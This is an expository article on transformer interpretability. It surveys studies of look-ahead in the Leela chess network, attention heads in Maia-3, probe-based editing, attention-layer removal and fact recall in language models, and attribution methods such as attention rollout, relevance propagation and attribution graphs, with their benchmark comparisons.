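Leela, the 15-layer chess network whose input is the current board, normally guides a search program that tries out possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search to find out whether it looks ahead by itself. In one of their puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. To work out why the knight move wins, the network has to represent the rook move two moves ahead.

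The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller, weaker version doesn't. Activation patching also needs a second board for each puzzle, so they generated many small changes, such as adding or removing a piece, and looked for ones that strongly affected Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network. Both networks have presumably learned simple rules of thumb, so whatever in Leela responds to such a change is probably more sophisticated than those rules.

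They then copied the vector for one square at one layer from the altered board into the run on the original board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the move's probability. In early layers, the altered square mattered most, since nothing else differed between the two boards. In the middle layers, the rook's future square (h4 in the example) became important. Copying its vector at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In the late layers, the knight's square, g6, mattered most.

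Only attention can carry information from h4 to g6. When the team patched Leela's 360 heads one at a time, L12H12 had a much larger average effect than any other. They then set the attention weight from g6 to h4 in this head to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to 18%. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each board, and removing this one had a much larger effect than removing all 4,095 other weights in the head.

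L12H12 is in the thirteenth of the fifteen layers. A map of the last layer's attention would not show this transfer, because g6 has already received the information by then. Even a map of L12H12 would often be hard to interpret, since the weight from g6 to h4 was the largest in the head in only 29.8% of puzzles.

Other heads take part too. The network has 78 heads that attend along the lines of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves, spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers. In the example, the ablation would stop the rook heads from moving information from h4 to any square except the rook's starting square. On puzzles with longer solutions, this kind of ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Ablating the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect.

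The team also trained a probe to predict where the player's next piece would land. The probe compares the vector at g6 with the vector at every other square, much as an attention head does. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. Accuracy was this high partly because every puzzle has a single best line and Leela solves all of them. The patching and the single-weight ablation show that Leela uses this information, which the probe alone couldn't establish.

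### Different heads for different puzzles

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that L12H12's importance depends heavily on the type of puzzle. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece the player just moved and the player's next move lands on a different square, as in the example. When all three moves land on different squares, no head has a strong effect.

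Jenner and colleagues' filtering favoured the first kind of puzzle. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's move in 83% of their puzzles, up from 47% before filtering. They noticed this and reported weaker results for the other puzzles. The large average effect they found for L12H12 therefore reflects sacrifices more than Leela's play in general.

Cruz also tested longer puzzles, in which L12H12 seems to bring back information from the fifth and seventh moves too (counting both players' moves). L12H12 is most active when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 responds more to lines that don't. L13H3 plays a similar role for some other patterns. None of the heads Cruz singled out is in layer 14, the last layer.

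In another test, Leela rated two moves about equally. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that the network evaluates both lines. Cruz doesn't claim to know whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### When the last MLP overrules the attention

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela and had each layer's provisional prediction play chess. The results are Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength:

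| Prediction taken after layer | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The last layer adds almost 600 rating points, enough that the stronger player would be expected to score about 97% of the points in a match. The last layer clearly matters for Leela's play, but the table doesn't separate the effect of its attention from that of its MLP. The logit lens also can't detect information that the network hasn't yet turned into a preference for a move. For example, the rating hardly rises between layers 5 and 11, although patching shows that Leela represents future moves in some of those layers.

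In some puzzles, the last layer replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the logit lens shows the correct move at an intermediate layer but the full network plays a different one. L12H12 seems to work normally in these puzzles. In over a tenth of them, zeroing its one important weight again cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution was still present after layer 14's attention and disappeared only after the final MLP. Attention maps can't explain those mistakes, because the network lost the solution after the last attention layer. The team thinks the cause is a learned preference for safe moves, since the network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. When they adjusted the residual stream at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network,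 Leela, solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

### The knight head in Maia-3

Attention maps over chess squares, such as Leela's, can mislead even though they look easy to interpret. One example comes from Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. Litman studied head L5H5 in its smallest version, which has 5 million parameters and 8 layers. Part of the head's attention follows the L-shaped move of a knight, and the head at first appeared to detect knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, here the king and queen.

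The early evidence pointed strongly to L5H5. Under the logit lens, the fork's score usually jumped right after the attention in layer 5. Removing L5H5's output lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. Removing L5H5 also stopped the fork from being the network's top move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any of the other heads.

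However, all the forks in this test were knight moves, so the result couldn't distinguish a head for forks from a head for knights. The researcher then removed L5H5 in positions with other kinds of moves:

| Move | Average change in its logit |
|---|---|
| Pawn forks king and queen | +0.10 |
| Knight makes an empty threat against a queen | +0.56 |
| Knight makes an empty threat against a rook | +0.13 |
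| Bad knight move that makes a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad knight move that threatens nothing | +0.78 |

A positive number means that the head normally lowers the move's logit. The head raises the logits of good knight moves and lowers those of bad ones, especially moves that threaten nothing. It isn't a fork detector, since the logits of pawn forks hardly changed.

The researcher concluded that L5H5 mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. Almost every position offers such a move, while forks of the king and queen are rare, so suppression is probably the head's most frequent effect, even though its support for a fork is nearly four times as strong.

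L5H5 is two layers before the last, so a map of last-layer attention would leave it out. Its own attention map wouldn't reveal its function either. A knight-shaped pattern could come from either a fork detector or a head that rejects bad knight moves, because attention weights don't show whether the head's output raises or lowers a logit. Even ablating the head was misleading until the researcher tried it on other moves.

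### More skill, deeper attention

Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so the same network can imitate weak and strong players. Litman used a larger version, with 23 million parameters, to see whether the rating changes which heads matter. He removed each of its 128 heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 Elo and measured the effect on the logit of a given move. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect. For example, effects of 0.6 in layer 2 and 0.2 in layer 6 give an average of 3.

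Between the lowest and highest settings, this average shifted 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and a little over half a layer deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It also shifted deeper for moves that became less likely at higher settings, so growing confidence in a good move doesn't fully explain the shift.

Head L2H8 contributed about the same amount at every setting. The contributions of L5H2 and L7H12 grew four- to eightfold and together accounted for 30% of the heads' total effect on knight forks at 2500. L7H12 is in the last layer, so last-layer attention clearly contributes to the prediction here. Its attention map is harder to interpret than that of L5H2, which closely follows the knight's move. L7H12 follows the move more diffusely and sometimes attends to squares for no obvious reason.

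Maia-3 uses the same weights at every skill setting, so a last-layer attention map could cover more of the computation when the network imitates a strong player than when it imitates a weak one. The map would not show this difference.

### Probing and editing in chess networks that read moves

Like Othello-GPT, some chess networks must work out the board from a list of moves. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) trained a 12-layer network of this kind on 94 million games and compared the depth at which a probe reads the board best with the depth at which editing the board works best.

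A linear probe predicted which piece, if any, was on each square, and its colour. It was right 78% of the time before the first layer and 95% after each of the sixth, seventh and eighth layers. Accuracy then dipped slightly but stayed at or above 93%.

The team edited the board by subtracting the probe's direction for the piece that the network was about to move, which removed that piece. They then added up the probability that the network gave to moves that were still legal once the piece was gone. Without the edit, the total was about 41%, because the network's top move was usually illegal on the edited board. With the edit, it averaged 88.8%. Adding a random vector of the same length left the network's top move unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the effect depends on the edit's direction.

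Edits before the second layer had very little effect. They worked best between the third and seventh layers and then became less reliable, even though the board state could still be probed accurately. Davis and colleagues argue that early edits come before the network has computed the board state, and late edits come after the network has used it. Late edits seem to have failed in Othello-GPT for the same reason.

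Davis and Sukthankar had earlier examined attention maps in another 12-layer chess network. Three heads in the last layer had a diffuse pattern that appeared in no other layer. The maps were averages over 1,000 games, so a diffuse map could mean that a head always spreads its attention evenly, or that it attends sharply to different moves in different games. They favoured the second kind of explanation. Under the logit lens, much of the computation seemed complete after the ninth layer, although the best move often ranked first only in the last three layers. They couldn't determine what the last five layers do.

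### Disturbing earlier words in language models

Researchers can test at which layer a language model stops depending on earlier token positions. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the vectors at every position except the newest, starting at a chosen layer. They used three 32-layer models with 6 to 7 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B). For arithmetic they used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, because the other three did badly.

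In the noise test, they replaced the vectors at one layer with random ones of the same length, or shuffled the numbers within each vector. In the freeze test, later layers could attend only to the vectors as they stood at the chosen layer. They also tried skipping the attention in every layer from a certain point on. The table shows when a change did little or no harm:

| Task | Frozen vectors | Noise | Attention skipped |
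|---|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals | last half of the layers | last 30% | much like noise |
| Adding and subtracting single digits | last half | last 10% | never, accuracy fell to chance |
| Answering questions about a passage | from layer 20 (Llama2), 25 (Yi) or 30 (Mistral) | from layer 25–27 (Llama2 only) | from layer 27 (Llama2 only) |
| Summarising news | last 30% (Llama2), top layers (Yi) | top layers (Yi only) | top layers (Yi only) |

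In the capitals task, the model did little better than chance when the researchers altered the vectors before a certain layer, but accuracy usually rose abruptly once they made the change later. That layer ranged from 8 to 25, depending on the model and the kind of change.

In another test, the pair replaced the vector at "Italy" in questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" with the vector for "France" from another prompt. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, this changed the answer to "Paris". In the last third, the model still answered "Rome", apparently because the newest position already held the information needed for the answer. If a last-layer map highlighted "Italy", it would be highlighting a vector that no longer affects the answer.

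Ben Artzy and Schwartz conclude that language models work in two phases, first gathering information from earlier positions and then processing it at the newest one. This fits the capitals task well. It is less convincing for Mistral, which needed up-to-date vectors until layer 30 of 32 to answer questions about a passage as well as usual, and it doesn't explain why arithmetic fails without late attention.

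### Removing attention layers

Attention is slow on long inputs, so engineers want to remove some of it. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports that removing a third of the attention layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reduced average performance by 1.8% and made the model 18% faster. The removed layers were at the end of the network, where removing MLPs reduced performance much more.

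*Hopscotch* (2025) describes a method that learns which attention layers to skip and how to rescale the outputs of the remaining attention layers and MLPs. The method skipped up to seven attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with an average loss of less than 3%. The rescaling keeps the residual stream closer to what later layers normally receive, which suggests that some of the damage in simpler ablations comes from giving later layers unusual inputs rather than from missing information.

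Attention about three quarters of the way through a language model seems easier to remove than attention in the last layer, and the earliest attention layers are the hardest to remove. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks the attention layers of several models in the order one method would drop them. (The table's heading gives the opposite order, but the text makes clear that later layers go first.) For Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking starts with layers 24, 25, 22 and 23 and ends with 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last layer, 31, comes seventeenth out of 32. In Mistral-7B, the last layer comes ninth.

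These results are about average performance, so they don't show that the removed layers contributed nothing to a particular prediction. Other components can partly compensate for a missing layer. An average can also hide the complete loss of one skill. In Ben Artzy and Schwartz's tests, a model could name capitals without its late attention but needed it to add single digits. Losing the ability to add would barely change the score on a benchmark with little arithmetic.

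### How a model recalls a fact

A model that completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome" must get the fact from its weights. Work by Meng and others in 2022, and by Geva and others in 2023, led to a widely used account of how GPT-style models do this. Early MLPs at the last word piece of the subject, here "Italy", add facts about the subject to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then extracts the requested fact, the capital, and moves it to the newest position. The France experiment fits this account, because changing the country's vector no longer affects the output once later attention has collected the answer.

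In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the role of early MLPs in recalling facts across 17 models. They added noise to the subject, which made the model less likely to give the right answer, and then restored the original output of one attention layer or MLP at a time. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLPs at the end of the subject helped most. In Qwen models, restoring early attention there also helped a lot.

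They followed this with a second test. They restored the whole vector at one layer but kept the attention or MLP output in its noisy state, and measured how much of the benefit disappeared. The table shows the results for the layers where the effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Benefit lost without attention | Benefit lost without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
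| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

This test points to MLPs in all four models, including the Qwen model and the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, where restoring early attention had helped a great deal. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can reach a position by other routes when one attention layer fails. They therefore ran a third test, setting the outputs of attention or MLPs to zero in five consecutive layers and counting how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention greatly reduced this number in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, and they concluded that these models store many facts in early attention layers.

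The word "store" seems too strong to me. Many subjects span several word pieces, and only attention can bring the earlier pieces to the last one. A model that can't combine "Honus" with "Wagner" won't recall the right sport, even if an MLP stores the fact. Qwen's early attention may assemble the name before an MLP looks up the fact. The pattern also doesn't follow model families neatly. Blocking early attention hurt LLaMA-3.2-3B too, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

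Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every language model recalls facts the way GPT-2 does. It also shows how much a claim about a component's importance can depend on the test used. The disagreement is about the early layers, so a last-layer attention map would show neither of the proposed mechanisms.

### When late attention is necessary

Arithmetic is the best example of a task for which a language model needs its late attention. Ben Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to keep attending to the numbers because every one of them affects the answer. In the freeze test, Llemma did just as well when its upper half could attend only to vectors from halfway through the network. Late attention may therefore be necessary for collecting the numbers, but the numbers don't need further processing at their own positions past the halfway point.

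This explanation fits the last three or so layers less well. Random vectors at the earlier positions did little harm there, so the model evidently needed little information from those positions, but skipping the attention was still disastrous. The model might need what attention passes on from the newest position itself, as layer 7 of Othello-GPT may, or it might need the attention output to keep the residual stream in its usual range.

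Some evidence for the last possibility comes from a different model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a language model's weights into small subcomponents and traces how they lead to one prediction, the symbol ">". Removing all but one of the traced subcomponents that write layer 3's attention output lowered the symbol's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. It probably matters because it sets the typical size of the activations that later components rely on, not because it computes anything sophisticated.

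Layer 2 has a similar subcomponent, but keeping it and removing the others still reduced the probability to less than 0.001 in an adversarial version of the test. The prediction therefore depends on what layer 2's attention brings in. Removing each attention layer as a whole would have made layers 2 and 3 both look essential, although the attention weights in layer 3 explain very little about why the model predicted ">".

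## Methods that trace a prediction through every layer

Ablation and patching test one component at a time, and the researcher has to choose which. Several other methods combine all the layers of a single run into one map or graph. They differ in how much of the computation they include. Attention rollout uses only attention weights, while an attribution graph also traces what the MLPs do.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

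Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020. It starts from the attention weights of every layer, averaged over the heads. Let $A^l$ be the table of averaged weights in layer $l$, with one row for each position that gathers information. Rollout averages this table equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection because it lets each position keep its own content. It then multiplies the layers together:

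$$\hat{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{l} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}\hat{A}^{0}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The heat map is the row of $R$ for the position that makes the prediction.

In the three-position example, the prediction comes from position 3. The averaging changes its last-layer weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. In layer 0, it changes position 2's weights from 0.9 on position 1 and 0.1 on itself to 0.45 and 0.55.

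| Input | Calculation | Rollout | Without residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.40 × 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

These shares are exactly right for a network whose heads copy vectors unchanged and add the result to the stream. In a trained network, an attention layer may write a vector much shorter or longer than the stream it adds to, so an equal mix could be far off. The answer depends heavily on this assumption:

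| Assumed share of attention in the mix | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The top-ranked input changes from input 3 to input 1 as the share rises. Inputs 1 and 2 swap ranks at a share of about 0.49, so a tiny change in the assumed share near that value would reverse their order. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanations for breast MRI, describes rollout as empirically motivated but not theoretically justified.

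Rollout also leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the MLPs. Chefer and colleagues add that it can't distinguish evidence for a category from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel can both get high scores. Like the last layer's map, rollout's map is the same whether the category being explained is "cat" or "dog".

Multiplying many layers together can also make the rows of $R$ more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analyse this effect in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, using a classical result about such products. They measure how different the rows are by taking half the largest total difference between any two of them. When this number is small, every position has nearly the same map, so rollout mostly shows which inputs receive attention in general and hardly depends on which position is collecting it. The number shrank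 with depth in transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. They treat rollout as a description of the attention layers, not as an explanation of the prediction.

In a network with a causal mask, this convergence favours the first input. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row always gives that input all the credit, and any profile shared by all the rows must do the same. If every head in Othello-GPT spread its attention evenly over the moves so far, rollout at move 30 would give the opening move about 46% of the credit, even though no head singled it out and only four opening moves are possible.

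Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the mixed weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each input to the predicting position. Input 1's route through position 2 has capacities of 0.45 and 0.40. Rollout multiplies them to get 0.18, but attention flow uses the smaller one, 0.40. Adding the direct route's 0.05 gives input 1 a flow of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for input 2 and 0.55 for input 3. These flows don't add up to 1 because each is calculated separately. Chefer and colleagues say that attention flow sometimes agrees better than rollout with the effect of masking inputs, but they left it out of their own tests because it is much slower. It has the same limitations as rollout because it uses the same weights.

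### Maps that include the MLPs

An MLP works on one position at a time, but it can still change how much each input counts, because the vector at that position already contains information from several inputs and the MLP can amplify some of it. Suppose the vector is (3, 1), where the 3 came from word A and the 1 from word B. An MLP that ignores the first number and outputs five times the second adds (0, 5), which makes the vector (3, 6). Word B now accounts for more of the vector than word A.

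Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured this effect in real language models. Their method splits a layer's output at each position into one vector per source position and uses the lengths of those vectors as the cells of a map. This extends the weighted vector lengths they used in their earlier work on attention.

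Attention, residual connections and normalisation split up neatly this way, but an MLP's nonlinear function does not. For example, a neuron might pass on positive numbers and block negative ones. If it receives 5 from one position and −2 from another, it outputs 3. Applying the function to each input separately gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of 3. The team therefore used integrated gradients, a method that scales all the inputs up from zero together and adds up each one's effect on the output along the way. Here it assigns 5 and −2, which add up to the correct output of 3.

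The researchers compared the maps before and after each component in 11 BERT-type models and two small GPT-style ones. They measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two maps, so 0 means the component left the order of the cells unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the MLPs changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, and layer normalisation changed them more, by 0.27 and 0.38. The MLPs often strengthened links between parts of the same word or phrase, such as "soap" and "opera", or the pieces "stud" and "ies". The residual connection and normalisation around an MLP tended to weaken its effect, so a map of the MLP alone would exaggerate what it does.

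These maps are more complete than attention maps, but each covers only one layer, and a vector's length doesn't show whether the vector raises or lowers a particular logit. The shares also depend on where the calculation starts. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) used integrated gradients to separate the contributions of attention and MLPs within BERT's layers, then checked whether the combined shares matched those for the whole layer. The match depended mainly on the starting vectors chosen for the attention step.

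### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation works backwards from one logit. It takes the activations from a run and divides the logit among the units that fed into it, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into that one, and so on down the network. If unit $j$ has activation $x_j$ and connects to unit $i$ with weight $w_{ji}$, its relevance is

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_k x_k w_{ki}}\, R_i$$

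If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation rule.

Residual connections make relevance propagation unstable. If the residual stream holds 101 and an MLP adds −100, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. The total is still correct, but the individual shares can grow very large over many layers. Chefer and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the shares at every addition and every attention step. They then multiply the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, and set negative results to zero. Finally, they average over the heads, add the identity matrix, and multiply the layers' matrices together as rollout does.

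The MLPs now affect the result because both the relevance and the gradient pass backward through them. The map also depends on the category, so "cat" and "dog" can get different maps. It still leaves out all evidence against the category.

The same researchers' follow-up, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), dropped the relevance calculation and multiplied each gradient by the plain attention weight. On a standard vision transformer, the scores changed by less than one point out of 100. In the original paper, leaving out the gradients and keeping the relevance had lowered the scores by about two points or less. The gradients and the relevance evidently carry much of the same information.

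AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, carries relevance through the attention layers, including the queries and keys, so it can credit whatever determined where a head attended. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that AttnLRP and other earlier methods discarded the relevance belonging to information about each item's place in the sequence. Transformers need this information, and discarding its relevance breaks the conservation rule. The omission could matter a lot in Othello-GPT, where heads follow one player by counting moves.

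Their version gives token positions their own share of the relevance. On LLaMA-3 8B answering multiple-choice questions, they rebuilt the prompt from its most relevant pieces and scored how quickly the model's answer recovered. AttnLRP scored 0.365 and the new method 0.377. Position relevance alone scored 0.374. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that positions carry an important signal. It may also mean that the test doesn't separate good relevance maps from mediocre ones very well, since such different maps scored almost the same.

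The propagation rules have to fit the network. *HiLRP* (2026) applied attention-aware relevance propagation to five vision networks that reduce the image's resolution in stages, without adding rules for the reduction steps. In four of them, the relevance fell to exactly zero deep in the network, and in the fifth it grew more than threefold. A heat map could still look convincing after such a failure, so it helps to check the total relevance.

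### Attribution graphs

A heat map may identify the inputs that mattered, but it doesn't show the steps between them and the prediction. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps. Researchers first train transcoders to imitate the MLPs. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the possible outputs and the transcoder features active on a given prompt. The researchers then hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they took on that prompt. This makes everything between two features linear, so an edge can be a single number that measures how much one feature adds to the other's input. He et al. held attention weights fixed in the same way in their Othello network.

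Holding the attention weights fixed makes the arithmetic possible, but it leaves out why the heads attended where they did. In the "Dursley" example, the graph would have an edge from the earlier "urs" to the prediction "urs", but none from the first "D", which mattered only because it made the head attend to "urs".

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, a set of early results from the AI company Anthropic, regard this as the main remaining problem. Their example is a multiple-choice question, where all the interesting reasoning goes into choosing which answer to attend to. They were trying to explain a head's attention weights by breaking its queries and keys into matching pairs of features. Each pair produces a table of attention scores, and the sum of these tables, after softmax, should reproduce the head's attention map. A researcher could then see which pairs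 led the head to one answer rather than another.

The graphs also add up all the routes through attention between two features, so you can't tell from an edge which head or layer carried the information. Adding features for attention outputs shows the layer, but these features aren't tied to particular heads. The team found the added features only moderately useful, because they were often easy to guess from the rest of the graph.

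Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 features to describe what one attention layer moves in an 18-layer language model, letting each feature use a combination of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the description usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. In another test on the same model, one set of features covering layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate sets. These results suggest that some of what attention does is spread over several heads, and even over distant layers, so a map of one layer would show only part of it. The researchers ask readers to treat all this as preliminary.

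### Head-to-head tests

Chefer and colleagues compared several methods on a standard vision transformer. They tested segmentation by checking the maps against the true outlines of objects in 4,276 images. They tested perturbation by masking 10% to 90% of the pixels in each of 50,000 images and recording the average accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall only slightly when the least relevant pixels are masked first, and sharply when the most relevant are masked first.

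| Measure | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Chefer method, last layer only | Chefer method, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels classified correctly | 67.8 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Average precision | 80.2 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| Overlap with the outline | 46.4 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Accuracy, least relevant masked first (higher is better) | 45.6 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| Accuracy, most relevant masked first (lower is better) | 24.0 | 20.1 | 18.0 | 17.0 |

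Last-layer attention doesn't beat rollout on any of the five measures. But the Chefer method beats rollout on four of them even when it uses only the last layer. In this test, weighting the attention by its effect on the prediction helped more than including every layer.

Last-layer attention did beat rollout in the follow-up paper, on an object detector called DETR. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder then attends to the encoder's output once for every possible object. The researchers turned each method's maps into object masks for 5,000 images. Last-layer attention had an average precision of 5.6, rollout 0.1 and the new method 13.1. All three scores are low, even though the researchers relaxed the required overlap and left out small objects, so the test mainly shows that rollout transfers badly to this design.

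Rollout also does poorly on some text tasks. Mihaila compared the words that each method picked out in BERT with the words that people had marked as important. The scores are F1 scores:

| Method | Film sentences | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words marked at random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Method from Chefer's follow-up | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
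| Mihaila's trained network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The difference between last-layer attention and rollout is clear for film sentences but within the margin of error for the other two tasks. None of the twelve existing methods did better than random marking on grammar, so the grammar column is hard to use for ranking them.

Jia and colleagues compared four methods on the same small vision transformer, using images of faults in semiconductor wafers. They set the highest-ranked pixels to zero step by step and averaged the probability of the original prediction, so lower scores are better. Rollout scored 0.211, last-layer attention 0.367 and a random order 0.480. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's vectors by their gradients, scored 0.492, no better than the random order. RISE scored best, at 0.093, without using the network's internals. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times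 and records how the output changes. On photographs of manufactured products, RISE scored 0.656, rollout 0.770 and last-layer attention 0.857, the same order as on the wafers. Grad-CAM was not tested on these photographs.

When the researchers removed pixels from the wafer images by blurring them instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 on the one network they retested. Blurring a small defect may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, so it isn't clear which method is the fairer test.

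In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), rollout scored well below newer methods in a test that removed all 196 image patches one at a time. The score is the difference between the areas under two curves, one for removing the least important patches first and the other for removing the most important first. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rollout scored 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34 and the paper's own method 0.38. On a two-category task from another collection, they scored 0.15, 0.40 and 0.46 respectively.

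Including more layers in rollout doesn't always improve it. Im and colleagues report that rollout over selected layers estimated relevance better than last-layer attention or rollout over all layers.

Some published comparisons use faithfulness correlation, a measure that can't separate the methods. It removes groups of patches and checks whether the groups with higher total scores cause larger drops in the output. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), rollout scored −0.023, AttnLRP scored −0.009, and the other methods also scored close to zero. *HiLRP* also found that the measure didn't separate the methods and stopped using it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* also found rollout very stable when the image changed slightly, but only because its maps were nearly flat.

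### Why a good outline isn't enough

The segmentation scores reward a map for matching the object's outline, which makes the map plausible to people but doesn't show that it is faithful to what the network used. A program that finds outlines could get an excellent score without running the classifier. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and get a bad score.

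On Jia and colleagues' product photographs, rollout's maps overlapped with the true defects about twice as much as RISE's did for the same vision transformer (0.244 against 0.116), but RISE was better at finding the pixels whose removal changed the prediction.

Mihaila argues that agreement with people is the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, because deleting words produces unnatural sentences, other parts of the network may compensate, and there is no true explanation to compare against. These are real problems, as the blurred wafers show. But Mihaila's network learns only from cases the classifier got right, using words that people or a language model marked as important. If a classifier relied on an irrelevant word, this network could easily highlight the words a person would expect instead, which would be a serious failure for anyone using the explanation to look for mistakes.

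A good deletion score doesn't show that an explanation reflects how the network computes its answer. RISE can show which pixels affect the output, but two networks could respond identically to every masked image and still compute their answers in different layers. Testing a claim about a layer requires intervening on that layer.

Deletion is an awkward test for Othello-GPT because removing one move from the middle of a game often makes later moves illegal. Probes are a more direct check. For the disc on D3, a researcher could test whether a tracing method credits position 16, which supplied the disc's colour, or position 18, which had the wrong colour.

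### Costs and uses

Rollout needs one run of the network, and relevance propagation adds roughly one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training. Jia and colleagues suggest using rollout when an operator needs an explanation immediately and RISE for checks that can wait. Attribution graphs take the most work to set up because someone has to train the replacement features for each model first.

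| Method | Cost for one prediction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | One run | Where does the predicting position attend in the last layer? |
| Rollout | One run and one matrix multiplication per layer | How do the attention weights link each input to the prediction, if every layer is an equal mix? |
| Attention flow | One run and a separate flow calculation for each input | How much could pass from each input through the attention weights? |
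| Vector-length maps with MLPs | One run, with every vector split by source | How much of a layer's output comes from each position? |
| Relevance propagation | One run and about one backward pass | How does one logit divide among the inputs under the chosen rules? |
| RISE | 4,000 runs in Jia and colleagues' tests | Which parts of the input change the output when hidden? |
| Attribution graph | One run and a trace for each active feature, after training the features | Which features led to the output, given where the heads attended? |
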